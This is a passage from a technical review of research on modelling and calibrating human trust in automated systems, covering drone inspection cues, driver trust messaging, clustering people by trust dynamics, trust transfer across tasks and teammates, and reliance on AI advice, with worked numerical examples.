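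The program gave a cue when a participant chose automatic inspection during the storm and had already done so recently in that storm. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group received no cues.

Of the 194 people who joined, 116 inspected at least 15 checkpoints in time. The table compares their first six checkpoints, in good weather, with the 10th to 15th, in the storm.

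| Cue | People | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, storm | Accuracy, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

All four groups with cues, but not the group without them, did significantly more manual inspections in the storm than in good weather. In direct comparisons between groups, however, only the written message led to significantly more manual inspections than no cue. It also improved sensitivity, a measure of how well the inspections distinguished roads with potholes from those without. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups.

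The differences in accuracy are still about what the choices would predict. Manual inspections in the storm were right 86% of the time, so people who did 63% of them by hand should have been right about

$$0.63 \times 0.86 + 0.37 \times 0.50 \approx 73\%$$

of the time. For the group without cues, the prediction is 58%. Both are within two points of the results. Even with the message, participants left more than a third of the inspections to a system that was no better than a coin toss.

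The experiment measured choices and performance, so it doesn't show whether the cues changed trust. A participant could take the message as a hint to inspect by hand without trusting the automatic system any less. It is also unclear how much the timing of the cues mattered. The researchers assumed from the weather whether the person or the machine would do better, so the program did not estimate this in real time. Everyone flew into the same storm, so showing all participants the message when the storm began might have worked just as well.

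The result for the group without cues differs from the results of studies in which continuous reliability information helped. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* describes a study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots made more accurate decisions about ice on their aircraft when they saw updated confidence values instead of one overall figure. Okamura and Yamada suggest that their participants might have needed more time to understand what the indicator meant.

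A person may also have good reasons to use a less accurate machine, such as saving time or doing a second task. Okamura and Yamada propose allowing for this by multiplying $P_{\text{man}}$ by a coefficient $\gamma$. With the storm's figures and $\gamma$ at 0.5, manual accuracy counts as 43%, below the machine's 50%, so using the machine no longer counts as overtrust. This is reasonable for finding potholes when time is short, but it would be dangerous in a car, where lowering $\gamma$ because the driver wants to keep reading could suppress warnings he needs.

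The experiment tested only overtrust, and the method does not guarantee that people's choices will settle at the right balance. A cue can also fail to change a person's mind. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes another method, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator, which addresses this by comparing how likely the person is to rely on the machine when given a cue and when not.

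### Messages to drivers

The Kalman filter for drivers described earlier comes from *Real-Time Estimation of Drivers' Trust in Automated Driving Systems* (Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2020). A car can use such an estimate to choose what to say to a driver. Azevedo-Sa (2020) presents a framework that identifies when a driver's trust is too high or too low for the car, then changes the style of communication to warn or encourage the driver.

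In the reported results, the messages raised the trust of drivers who trusted the car too little and lowered the trust of those who trusted it too much. They also cut the average length of periods of miscalibrated trust by about 40%.

This is more direct evidence than the drone experiment that trust can be changed in both directions. But time spent miscalibrated doesn't measure safety, since a short period of overtrust just before a takeover could matter more than a long one on an empty road. Trust can also recover without help, as it did in the simulator studies by Kraus and colleagues, so adaptive messages have to do better than ordinary experience. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) offers a useful design for this comparison, combining initial overtrust or undertrust with three levels of car performance (95%, 80% and 70%).

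The timing of a message may matter as much as its wording. In an experiment by Mishler, drivers completed a drive in which an automated car made an error, and then received a message intended to lower or repair their trust. The results were mixed, and Mishler suggests that a message during the error or soon afterwards could be more effective.

### A wrong estimate in a closed loop

If a program only records its estimates of trust, a wrong one does little harm. When the program acts on its estimates, it can push a person's trust away from the right level. Suppose the estimate is always off by $\delta$:

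$$\hat{T} = T + \delta$$

If the controller adjusts its messages until the estimate equals the machine's capability $C$, the person's true trust ends up at

$$T = C - \delta$$

For example, a car's capability and the driver's trust are both 70, but the estimate of trust is 15 points too low. The car encourages the driver to trust it more until the estimate rises from 55 to 70. The driver's true trust is then 85, but the controller does not correct it because the estimate matches the car's capability. More frequent measurements from the same estimator would not reveal the error, but an occasional trust report from the driver could if it is accurate.

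Errors of this size are realistic, since the Kalman filter for drivers had typical errors of up to 20 points. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* also concludes that its model must improve before real-world use and proposes adapting a group model to each driver.

A delayed estimate can also make trust swing around its target. Suppose each message raises trust by 5 points, the target is 80, and the estimate lags two messages behind. When the estimate reaches 80, true trust is already 90. The car then sends warnings to lower trust, which falls to 70 before the estimate is back at 80. The messages keep trust swinging even though the car's capability hasn't changed. Making smaller corrections, or ignoring small gaps between the estimate and the target, would reduce the swings but also slow the controller's response to real overtrust.

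Corrections can also change how behaviour relates to trust. An estimator fitted to data from people who received no cues would count a switch to manual inspection as falling trust, even if the person was only following a hint. Akash and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their transparency controller. They fitted its model to missions with fixed transparency, but the controller sometimes changed the display rapidly from one building to the next, which could affect trust and workload.

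The controller might withdraw useful evidence because it lowers its estimate of trust when a participant rejects advice, even if the advice was wrong. Suppose it estimates a 0.9 probability that a participant's trust is high, and the participant uses the thermal images to spot an error. When the participant rejects the advice, the estimate falls to 0.16. The two policies that use the images show them when this estimate is very high, so the controller may withdraw the images just after they helped the participant catch an error.

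### Keeping trust sufficient

Much research on robots in teams concerns ways to repair trust after a failure, such as apologies, promises or explanations. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, the 2026 paper that proposes trust satisficing, Webb and Hunt note that the evidence on repair is mixed. Apologies work better soon after the failure, and explanations work less well when the failure is severe. They propose monitoring trust throughout a mission and acting before it becomes too low for the next task.

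A team might let a slow rover map an empty building by itself but want much more assurance before letting an unreliable drone fly near civilians. If a task requires a trust level of 70 and the operator's trust is 60, the robot could try to raise the operator's trust by explaining what it is doing. Alternatively, the operator could take over the steering, which might lower the required trust to 40. This second option, which Webb and Hunt call variable autonomy, lets the team continue without raising the operator's trust.

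Their plan starts before the mission, when the team surveys its members' trust, explains what the robots can do and where they may fail, and agrees on when control will pass between people and robots. During the mission, each robot keeps one model of how much others trust it and another of how much it should trust them. Afterwards, the team uses the logs to check those estimates and simulate what would have happened if the robots had acted differently.

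The paper does not report a test of the whole plan. Its closest evidence comes from an experiment by Webb and colleagues on a possible trust signal. Each of the 22 participants worked with two robots in a test area of about 200 square metres, while a tracking system recorded how they moved. Changes in participants' trust, surveyed before and after the mission, correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. After a deliberate interruption in communication, one participant said that no trust remains once it has been broken.

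The correlation suggests that movement might help estimate trust, but it doesn't show that a robot could detect falling trust in time or respond usefully. An interruption in communication could also disturb people's movements and their trust separately, in which case matching movements would reveal little about trust on a mission where communication worked.

The proposal also needs a clearer rule for choosing between its remedies. Webb and Hunt suggest giving priority to those that experiments have found effective. If "effective" means raising trust the most, the robot might reassure an operator who is right to doubt it. Webb and Hunt do include warnings to lower excessive trust, and variable autonomy for tasks where a robot shouldn't have full control. A safe version would check the robot's capability first and raise trust only if the robot can do the task.

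### The manipulation objection

All these systems choose information partly for its effect on a person. Critics can object that this is manipulation, because the person thinks the display only describes the machine, but its designer also wants it to change their behaviour. The planner that gives bad advice to people who do the opposite of what it recommends is an extreme case, but a system can steer people without telling them anything false.

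With $\zeta$ at 0.50, the transparency controller always aims to increase trust when the robot recommends heavy armour, although 30% of those recommendations are false alarms. Participants did not know the failure rate, and this policy never showed them the thermal images they could have used to check the advice. Even if everything on the screen accurately reported the robot's readings, participants could still be left with too favourable a view of the robot.

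One reply is to make calibrated trust the goal instead of high trust. A machine with this goal has to lower people's trust when it performs badly, even if they then use it less. This depends on how accurately the machine estimates its own capability. A robot that estimates its reliability at 95% when the true figure is lower would encourage overtrust, even though its goal is calibrated trust.

Calibration is also different from getting people to make the choice the designer wants. In the building search, a person can correctly believe that recommendations of light armour are right 70% of the time and still reject one, because an injury adds 20 seconds. The controller classifies this rejection as low trust and favours it because rejecting the advice saves time. Telling participants the failure rate would let them work out the better choice themselves, although it would take some explanation.

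A designer can also tell people how the system adapts, for example that a warning appears when they seem to rely on the machine too much, or that the machine sometimes hides images to save time. This lets them dispute the machine's estimate of their trust, but it would also change the behaviour used to make that estimate. Someone who knows that the drone gives a cue for overtrust may take the absence of a cue as reassurance, so a failure to detect overtrust would do more harm. Researchers would need to fit and test their models with people who know how the system works.

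The remaining reply is to restrict corrections to accurate information. This would allow the message in the drone experiment, since manual inspection really was better in the storm, but not a friendly face or a confident voice used only to raise trust. But the building search shows that a controller can still mislead people by choosing which accurate facts to show. A stronger rule would let people open the hidden evidence whenever they want. The controller could then keep the thermal images off the main screen to save time, and a participant who doubted the robot could still look at them before choosing her armour.

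## New people, new tasks and several machines

Researchers usually fit a trust model to people who do one kind of task with one machine. In ordinary use, the model may have to handle a user who has never reported their trust, a robot that switches tasks, or a team that shares several robots.

### How much data a newcomer must supply

The easiest option for a newcomer is an average model, which uses the same parameters for everyone and needs no data from that person. An individual model uses only the newcomer's own data. A group model assigns the newcomer to one of a few types and uses parameters fitted to earlier users of that type. A designer can also start from the average and adjust it as the newcomer's data arrive, as Guo and Yang do with their prior.

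Suppose half of all users typically lose 1 point of trust after a failure and the other half lose 7, and each person's drops scatter around their typical value with a standard deviation of 4. The table shows the error (RMSE, in points) each method would make in estimating a person's typical drop.

| Failures seen | Average model | Individual model | Adjusted average | Group model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
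| 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

After one failure, the individual model is worse than ignoring the person's data. The group model is best after five failures, but a machine that works 90% of the time takes about 50 tasks to fail five times. The group model also benefits from the assumption that everyone in a group is the same. If people within each group differed with a standard deviation of 2, the group model's error could not fall below 2 points, however much data it had. The adjusted average's error would be 1.6 points after five failures.

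In Guo and Yang's test, the average error was almost the same with five training reports as with ten, but its standard deviation across people was much larger with five (0.079, compared with 0.053). With five reports, the model probably predicted trust very badly for a few newcomers, so ten seems a safer minimum. The method also needs complete ratings from earlier users.

### Grouping drivers

*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021) compared an average model with group models. Online participants watched a simulated car drive itself through ten intersections, where it braked either smoothly or late and hard. They pressed the space bar if they wanted to take over, and rated their trust after each intersection. The analysis covered 138 people.

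The researchers described each person by 12 features, including initial trust, how fast trust changed before, during and after the car's errors, and average trust at intersections with and without pedestrians. They condensed the features into three numbers and applied k-means clustering, which assigns each person to the nearest of several group centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The clustering produced a "confident" group of 102 people and a "skeptical" group of 36. The skeptical group started with less trust and lost it faster after an error.

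Liu and colleagues then fitted separate models to the two groups. One was a regression that used a person's last two trust reports, and the other was a Kalman filter that used takeovers instead. For comparison, they divided people by age, gender or driving style. The table shows how much each division reduced the mean squared error compared with the average model.

| People divided by | Regression | Kalman filter |
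|---|---|---|
| Trust dynamics | 29% | 31% |
| Age | 2% | 5% |
| Gender | 7% | −0.3% |
| Driving style | 11% | −2% |

A 31% lower mean squared error corresponds to a 17% lower RMSE. But the comparison favours the groups based on trust, because Liu and colleagues formed them from each person's trust reports over the whole drive, including the reports that the models then had to predict. Groups based on age and gender don't use those reports. If confident people's reports averaged 85 and skeptical people's averaged 45, both with a standard deviation of 15, predicting the average of a person's group would give a 58% lower mean squared error than predicting the overall average.

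A car could not group a new driver this way. Liu and colleagues suggest that a small amount of data would be enough to assign someone to a group, but they did not test this. A driver can rate their initial trust immediately, but on one of the routes the first error came at the sixth of the ten intersections, so the car would have no data on how the driver responds to errors until then.

### Predicting a person's type from a questionnaire

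If personality predicted a person's type, a questionnaire could identify a newcomer's type before their first task. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues looked for links between personality and type in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*. Their 45 participants guided a soldier through 100 houses. At each house, a drone advised them to send the soldier straight in or to deploy an armoured robot, which took about 10 seconds. If the soldier met a threat without the robot, the soldier lost 5 points of health.

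Since the advice traded time against safety, Bhat and colleagues had to define success. They counted a recommendation as successful if following it gave a better immediate reward than doing the opposite, and used these successes and failures in the Beta model. The model's RMSE was 0.127 with 20 training reports and another report every five houses, compared with 0.071 for Guo and Yang's model, which had the same amount of training and half as many later reports. The error may have been higher because some participants weighed time and health differently from the program, so they saw some of its successes as failures.

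Bhat and colleagues applied k-means to Guo and Yang's two features and found the same three types. Disbelievers had low expectations of automation, as mentioned earlier, and were less extraverted than oscillators. The abstract also describes them as less agreeable, but the pairwise comparisons on agreeableness fell just short of significance.

In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) repeated the search with 130 people and a threat detector that was right only 62% to 70% of the time. They found 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. Disbelievers again had lower expectations than the others and were less extraverted than oscillators. The groups did not differ in agreeableness this time.

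Seven of the 28 characteristics that Chung and Yang measured differed significantly between the types, whereas one or two would be expected to by chance. They used these seven to train a decision tree, which classifies people through a series of yes-or-no questions. It identified the right type with 70% accuracy, but calling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would also have been right for 70% of people (91 of 130). The tree may still be useful because it recognised some disbelievers and oscillators, but the test set had only about 26 people. They had also chosen the seven characteristics using data from all 130 people, including those in the test set.

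Asking people directly about their trust may work better than asking about their personality. The average fitted starting totals imply an initial trust of about 0.18 for disbelievers and 0.64 for Bayesian decision makers, so one or two early trust reports might identify many disbelievers. Oscillators started at about 0.52, so they would be harder to recognise until their ratings had fluctuated for a while.

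Low trust can also be justified. At 62% reliability, only eight of the detector's 44 alarms were correct, but 54 of its 56 "clear" signals were. Someone who distrusted the alarms was therefore well calibrated, and undertrusted the detector only if they also distrusted the "clear" signals. Disbelievers checked the images for themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for Bayesian decision makers. The two groups detected threats about equally well, but disbelievers scored lower on the second task, keeping a drifting circle centred on the screen.

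### Whether the groups match across studies

McMahon, Akash and colleagues (2020), in *On Modeling Human Trust in Automation*, grouped people by fitting Markov models to their behaviour. In this kind of clustering, a program typically fits a separate model to each group, moves each person to the group whose model best explains their actions, and repeats. Suppose one group follows advice 90% of the time and the other 60%. A person who follows seven of ten recommendations is then 3.7 times as likely under the second model:

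$$\frac{0.6^7 \times 0.4^3}{0.9^7 \times 0.1^3} \approx 3.7$$

McMahon and colleagues found two groups of people: "followers", who were inclined to trust automation, and "preservers", who were not. For each group, they computed a policy that adjusted the transparency of a decision aid on a reconnaissance mission. The policies differed, so they concluded that a single general policy would calibrate people's trust less well.

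| Study | Basis for the groups | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and Yang, Bhat and colleagues, Chung and Yang | Error of the Beta model, average log trust | Bayesian decision makers, oscillators, disbelievers |
| Liu and colleagues | Level of trust and its rate of change around errors | Confident, skeptical |
| McMahon and colleagues | Behaviour in response to advice | Followers, preservers |
| Williams and colleagues | How fast trust moves in good and bad spells | Ambivalent, pessimistic, optimistic |

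The three studies in the first row agree, but they share an author, two clustering features and an algorithm. Their agreement shows that the result can be repeated with other people and levels of reliability. It is weaker evidence that people come in three natural types. If most people have moderate trust and are easy to predict, while some have very low trust and others are hard to predict, clustering on these two features will tend to produce the same three groups even if there are no gaps between the groups.

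Liu and colleagues' skeptical group had low trust, like Chung and Yang's disbelievers, and the two groups were of similar size (26% and 19% of people, respectively). But skeptical people lost trust quickly after errors, while disbelievers' trust was consistently low. Liu and colleagues also have no group that matches the oscillators, because their features include average trust and its rate of change in each phase but don't directly measure how much trust fluctuates.

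A method that grouped people by how often they follow advice would probably put Chung and Yang's oscillators and Bayesian decision makers together, because they followed the detector without checking in 40% and 42% of trials respectively. Chung and Yang left behaviour out of their clustering because workload and self-confidence also affect it. The types therefore seem to depend heavily on the features used to define them. Applying two of the methods to the same people would show directly whether, for example, most disbelievers are also preservers, but none of these researchers did so.

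A group is also less useful if people's trust changes differently the next time they use the machine. *Inferring Takeover and Trust in SAE Level 2 Automated Vehicles*, a Purdue University thesis, describes an experiment in which people used a driving simulator twice, a week apart. Trust dynamics differed between the sessions, but the analysis suggested that a single model might capture both.

### Trust in tasks the person has not seen

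A person who has watched a robot pick up a bottle may trust it to pick up a can but not to follow someone across a room. Soh, Xie and colleagues studied this in two settings in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018). In one, a real robot picked up objects and moved around a room. In the other, participants wearing virtual-reality headsets rode in a simulated self-driving car that parked and handled junctions.

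The 32 participants first sorted 12 tasks by category and difficulty. They rated their trust in the robot on a seven-point scale for three of these tasks, watched it either succeed at two others or fail at both, and then rated the three tasks again. After the household demonstrations, trust in the demonstrated task differed by an average of 0.28 points from trust in a task of the same category and 1.78 points from trust in a task of another category.

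When the car succeeded, the difference also depended on the other task's difficulty, averaging 1.25 points if that task was easier and 2.43 points if it was harder. Failures seemed to have the opposite effect, lowering trust in harder tasks more than in easier ones, but this result was not significant.

Soh and colleagues therefore model trust as a function $\tau_t(x)$ that gives each task $x$ a value between 0 and 1. They represent each task as 50 numbers computed from the words in its description, such as "pick and place a glass cup". From the participants' ratings, the program learns to convert these numbers into positions in a task space, where two tasks lie close together if trust in one affects trust in the other.

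In the Bayesian version, the person has an uncertain opinion of the robot's ability at each task, with mean $\mu_t(x)$ and variance $v_t(x)$. Trust is the probability of success that this opinion implies:

$$\tau_t(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_t(x)}{\sqrt{\sigma_n^2 + v_t(x)}}\right), \qquad k(x,x') = e^{-d(x,x')^2}$$

Here $\Phi$ turns any number into a probability, $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $d$ is the distance between two tasks. The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical tasks and approaches 0 for distant ones. The first success raises $\mu$ for each task in proportion to that task's similarity to the observed one.

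Suppose trust starts at 0.50 for every task, $v_0$ and $\sigma_n^2$ are both 1, and the robot picks up a bottle. Trust that the robot can pick up another bottle rises to 0.67. Trust rises to 0.65 for picking up a can, with a similarity of 0.9, but only to 0.53 for a navigation task with a similarity of 0.2.

Similarity between two tasks is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why success transfers more readily to easier tasks. One remedy is to start the model with two imaginary past experiences, one good and one bad, and learn their positions in the task space from the data. Hard tasks can then start with low trust, so a success with an easy task may not persuade the person to trust the robot with a hard one.

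The neural version keeps a list of numbers $\theta_t$ that summarises what the person has seen, and combines it with the task's position $z_x$:

$$\tau_t(x) = S(\theta_t \cdot z_x)$$

$S$ is the same S-shaped function as in OPTIMo. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, updates $\theta_t$ after each demonstration. It learns the size of each update from the data, so it can describe people who do not follow Bayes' rule. A hybrid version adds a learned correction to the Bayesian update.

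Soh and colleagues tested the models on people withheld from training, then on tasks withheld from training. The table gives the average absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New task, household | New task, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| One trust level for all tasks | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
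| Bayesian, no past experiences | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Bayesian, imaginary past experiences | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Neural | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

The hybrid was the most accurate in every column, but an error of 0.16 is still about one point on the seven-point scale. The model in the third row transfers trust between similar tasks but starts with the same trust in all of them, and for new people it was hardly better than a single trust level. So most of the gain came from allowing for people's lower trust in a robot on some tasks before they have seen it do anything. The test scores include ratings from before the demonstrations, when there was nothing to transfer.

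The new tasks were also close to familiar ones. When the researchers withheld the lemon, for example, the training data still included the apple. Predictions based on word descriptions are less reliable for tasks that are less like the familiar ones. For a person who had seen the robot avoid obstacles but fail to pick up a lemon, the model predicted a plausible trust of 0.86 for "Go to the table", but also 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". Soh and colleagues explain that the descriptions don't capture physical constraints.

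### What teammates report

In a team, a person can also form an opinion of a robot that only a colleague has used. Guo and colleagues designed TIP (trust inference and propagation) to include this indirect experience. For direct experience, TIP updates the two running totals of the Beta model using the partial successes and failures described earlier. When a person hears a teammate's trust rating, TIP updates the totals by a different rule.

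If person $x$ hears that teammate $y$ trusts robot $A$ at $t^{y,A}$, the totals change as follows:

$$\alpha_k = \alpha_{k-1} + \hat{s}\; t_k^{x,y}\,\big[t_k^{y,A} - t_{k-1}^{x,A}\big]^+$$

$$\beta_k = \beta_{k-1} + \hat{f}\; t_k^{x,y}\,\big[t_{k-1}^{x,A} - t_k^{y,A}\big]^+$$

The plus sign means a negative difference counts as zero, so a higher rating adds to the good experience and a lower rating adds to the bad experience. The weights $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{f}$ describe how strongly the person responds to good and bad reports, and $t^{x,y}$ is their trust in the teammate.

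For example, Ines has totals of 10 and 10 for a drone, so her trust in it is 0.50. Her teammate Tom reports 0.80, which is 0.3 higher. If she trusts Tom at 0.9 and $\hat{s}$ is 10, $\alpha$ grows by 10 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 2.7, and her trust in the drone rises to 0.56. If she trusted Tom at only 0.3, her trust in the drone would rise to 0.52.

If Tom had also reported 0.50, neither total would change. So in the model, a teammate's agreement never makes a person's trust firmer, though in reality it might well do so. The rule also doesn't account for where Tom's opinion came from. If he based it on Ines's earlier ratings, she would be counting her own experience twice.

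Guo and colleagues tested TIP with 15 pairs of people and two drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, the two participants were randomly assigned one drone each, and each searched ten locations for threats. They rated the drone they had just used, saw their teammate's rating of the other one, and then rated the other drone and their teammate.

TIP had an RMSE of 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 for a version that used only direct experience. Both differences were statistically significant. However, these errors were calculated on the same ratings used to fit the models, so they don't show how well TIP would predict new ones. TIP also has six parameters for each person and drone, compared with four in the simpler version, and extra parameters nearly always improve the fit.

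The simpler version was a weak baseline because it cannot change a person's trust in a drone during a session in which only the teammate used it, which happened about half the time. Yet participants in those sessions saw the teammate's new rating just before giving their own. A better comparison would be a model that moves each person's trust a fixed fraction of the way towards the teammate's rating. If TIP predicted new ratings better than that model, it would suggest that trust in the teammate matters in the way TIP's equations specify.

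Larger teams would need far more data. With five people and ten robots, TIP has 300 parameters, and researchers would also need to measure each person's trust in every teammate. TIP treats the robots as unrelated, so one drone's failure doesn't change its estimate of trust in an identical drone. Soh and colleagues leave open whether trust transfers to a new but similar robot. If it does, a model could place robots in their own space, as it does with tasks, and use experience with one drone to predict trust in another.

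## Tracking trust in AI advice

A person supervising a drone that follows a coastline can see when it loses the coastline, but a person who takes advice from a classifier or a language model may not learn whether it was right until weeks later, if at all. For example, a doctor who sends a patient home on an AI system's advice may hear of a misdiagnosis only if the patient comes back.

People then need another way to judge the advice. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, cite a finding by Lu and Yin that people with little feedback use rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on an AI too much or too little. One possible rule is to count the advice as right whenever it matches one's own answer. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the user on 70%. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on

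$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$$

of the questions, and the AI looks worse than it is. If the AI errs only on questions that the user also gets wrong, they agree on 90%, and it looks better than it is.

Errors also vary by topic. A chatbot may be reliable on grammar but unreliable on train times, and its user can change the subject with every message, so a single level of trust is a poor description of how much the user trusts it.

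Researchers can observe whether a user agrees with AI advice, switches to it, rejects it or checks it elsewhere. Agreement is hard to interpret because the user might have reached the same answer alone. Some researchers therefore have people answer before seeing the advice, which makes every switch visible. Others show the advice beside the question, as many real products do, so they never see the unaided answer.

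### A Markov model of accepting advice

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, fitted a hidden Markov model with three levels of trust. It has a transition model and an observation model:

$$P(T_k \mid T_{k-1}, x_k, e_{k-1}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{accept}_k \mid T_k, x_k, e_{k-1})$$

Here $x_k$ is the context, meaning the details of the case and the penalty for a wrong decision. The feedback $e_{k-1}$ from the previous case takes one of four values, because the person either accepted or rejected the advice and the advice was either right or wrong. A third rule sets the starting level of trust from the first case and the person's background, such as age, education and familiarity with AI.

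The data came from 245 online participants, who each judged whether 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, participants saw a short profile and an AI prediction, which was right for 15 of the 20. They gained 10 points for a correct decision and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one, depending on their group. They learned the result of each decision immediately.

Li and colleagues trained the model on four fifths of the participants, predicted the decisions of the rest, and repeated this until they had tested everyone. Their model predicted individual decisions better than three general-purpose machine-learning methods, a model in which people weigh the gains and losses of accepting advice, and an explicit trust equation adapted from Hu and colleagues. The trust equation sometimes predicted the share of the whole group that would accept as well as their model did, but it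 was significantly worse at predicting individual decisions. The comparison did not include a simple rule that expects each person to keep accepting as often as they have so far.

Removing the previous feedback from either part of the model made its predictions significantly worse, but removing the context from the observation model did not. This suggests that the stakes and details of a case affect reliance mainly by changing trust. Higher stakes made trust slightly more stable, raising the chance that it would stay at the same level by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points.

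Feedback has larger effects. Among people at high trust who accepted the advice, those who learned it was right were 15 points more likely to stay at high trust than those who learned it was wrong. Unexpectedly, people at low trust who accepted the advice were 19 points more likely to stay at low trust if they learned it was right. This estimate may be unreliable, since people at low trust accept advice least often. It may also mean that the hidden levels are not quite levels of trust. Participants never rated their trust, and Li and colleagues labeled the levels low, medium and high by how often people at each level accepted advice.

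Even "accepted" is doubtful here, because participants didn't give their own answer before seeing the AI's prediction. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would still match its prediction in about 60% of cases, if their errors were unrelated to the AI's. The model would count all those matches as acceptances.

### Reliance when the unaided answer is hidden

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, deal with this problem by estimating what the person would have answered alone. They borrow a model from educational testing, in which the probability that person $i$ gets item $j$ right without help is

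$$q_{ij} = S(s_j a_i - d_j)$$

where $a_i$ is the person's ability, $d_j$ is the item's difficulty, $s_j$ is how sharply the item separates able people from less able ones, and $S$ is the same S-shaped function as in OPTIMo. If the AI's answer differs from the person's own, the person switches to it with probability $\rho$. When the AI is right, the person's final answer is therefore right with probability

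$$q_{ij} + (1 - q_{ij})\,\rho$$

Suppose someone would get 60% of a set of images right alone and gets 90% right with correct advice from the AI. Then $\rho$ is 0.75, because 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. Using the 90% agreement rate as the measure of reliance would overstate how readily this person follows the AI.

In the experiment, 60 people sorted 256 noisy pictures into 16 categories, such as chairs, dogs and boats. They saw the AI's suggestions beside 48 of every 64 pictures and classified the other 16 without help. Each participant worked with one of three classifiers, one less accurate than people on average, one about as accurate and one more accurate. The model estimated a separate switching probability for each combination of classifier, human confidence and AI confidence.

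To check these estimates, Tejeda and colleagues had another 75 people answer first and see the advice afterwards. Their switches followed the pattern the model had inferred for the first group. People switched most when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and more with the better classifiers. Because the two groups were made up of different people, the match supports the model's averages but does not show that the model can recover one person's strategy.

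The average strategy was also effective, beating 97%, 87% and 92% of randomly generated strategies for the three classifiers, in order of accuracy. This is a weak test, because many random strategies follow the AI more when its confidence is low than when it is high.

Tejeda and colleagues' model has two limitations for tracking trust. It treats the person's strategy as fixed, so it is an observation model without a transition model. It also needs other people's unaided answers to the same items (a median of 15 people per picture in this study), and chatbot users seldom ask identical questions. Where cases do repeat, as in screening medical images, a modeller could put its treatment of agreement inside a Markov model like Li and colleagues' to track changes in trust without counting coincidental agreement as reliance.

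The *Mix and Match* framework treats users as a mixture of types, each with its own way of using advice, and infers the types from limited data. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) models how different forms of assistance change the weight people give to each piece of information. If the form matters, an estimator fitted to data from users who saw only predictions may fail once the product adds explanations.

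### Learning what the AI's confidence means

Many AI systems show a confidence score with each answer, and the score may be consistently too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, studied how people learn to correct for this. Their model splits trust into two parts:

$$\log\frac{v_k}{1-v_k} = b_k + w_k \log\frac{c_k}{1-c_k}$$

The AI's stated confidence is $c_k$, and $v_k$ is the person's own estimate of the chance that it is right. Baseline trust $b_k$ raises or lowers that estimate at every level of confidence, and sensitivity $w_k$ sets how much the stated confidence matters. After each outcome $g_k$, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, both parts move in proportion to the surprise:

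$$b_{k+1} = b_k + \eta_b\,(g_k - v_k), \qquad w_{k+1} = w_k + \eta_w\,(g_k - v_k)\log\frac{c_k}{1-c_k}$$

The average participant started with $b$ at 0.60 and $w$ at 0.69, and so expected an AI that claimed 80% confidence to be right 83% of the time. If the AI then made a mistake at that confidence, $b$ would fall to 0.22 and $w$ to 0.63, using the rates fitted to people who had an overconfident AI (0.46 for $b$ and 0.05 for $w$ after an error). The person would then expect an answer given with 80% confidence to be right 75% of the time.

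The 200 participants watched moving dots and saw the AI's judgement of which colour had more dots. They then said whether the AI was right and learned the answer immediately. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help them decide. The AI was right half the time in every group.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
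| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Within 50 trials, most people corrected for a score that was too high or too low. The reversed score was much harder to correct for, and 44% of that group failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials. In the other groups, fewer than 15% failed.

An estimator with a single level of trust would give misleading results for a person who has learned such a pattern. If she accepts an answer given with 90% confidence, rejects one given with 60% and accepts the next at 90%, its estimate of her trust would fall and then recover, even though she applied the same rule throughout. But the fitted learning rates depended heavily on the AI, so a designer could not simply reuse them for a new one. After a right answer, the rate for sensitivity was 0.55 in the group with the overconfident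 AI and 0.04 in the group with the underconfident one. Learning was also unusually easy here, since someone who used the scores perfectly would have been right 97% of the time.

### Explanations that depend on trust

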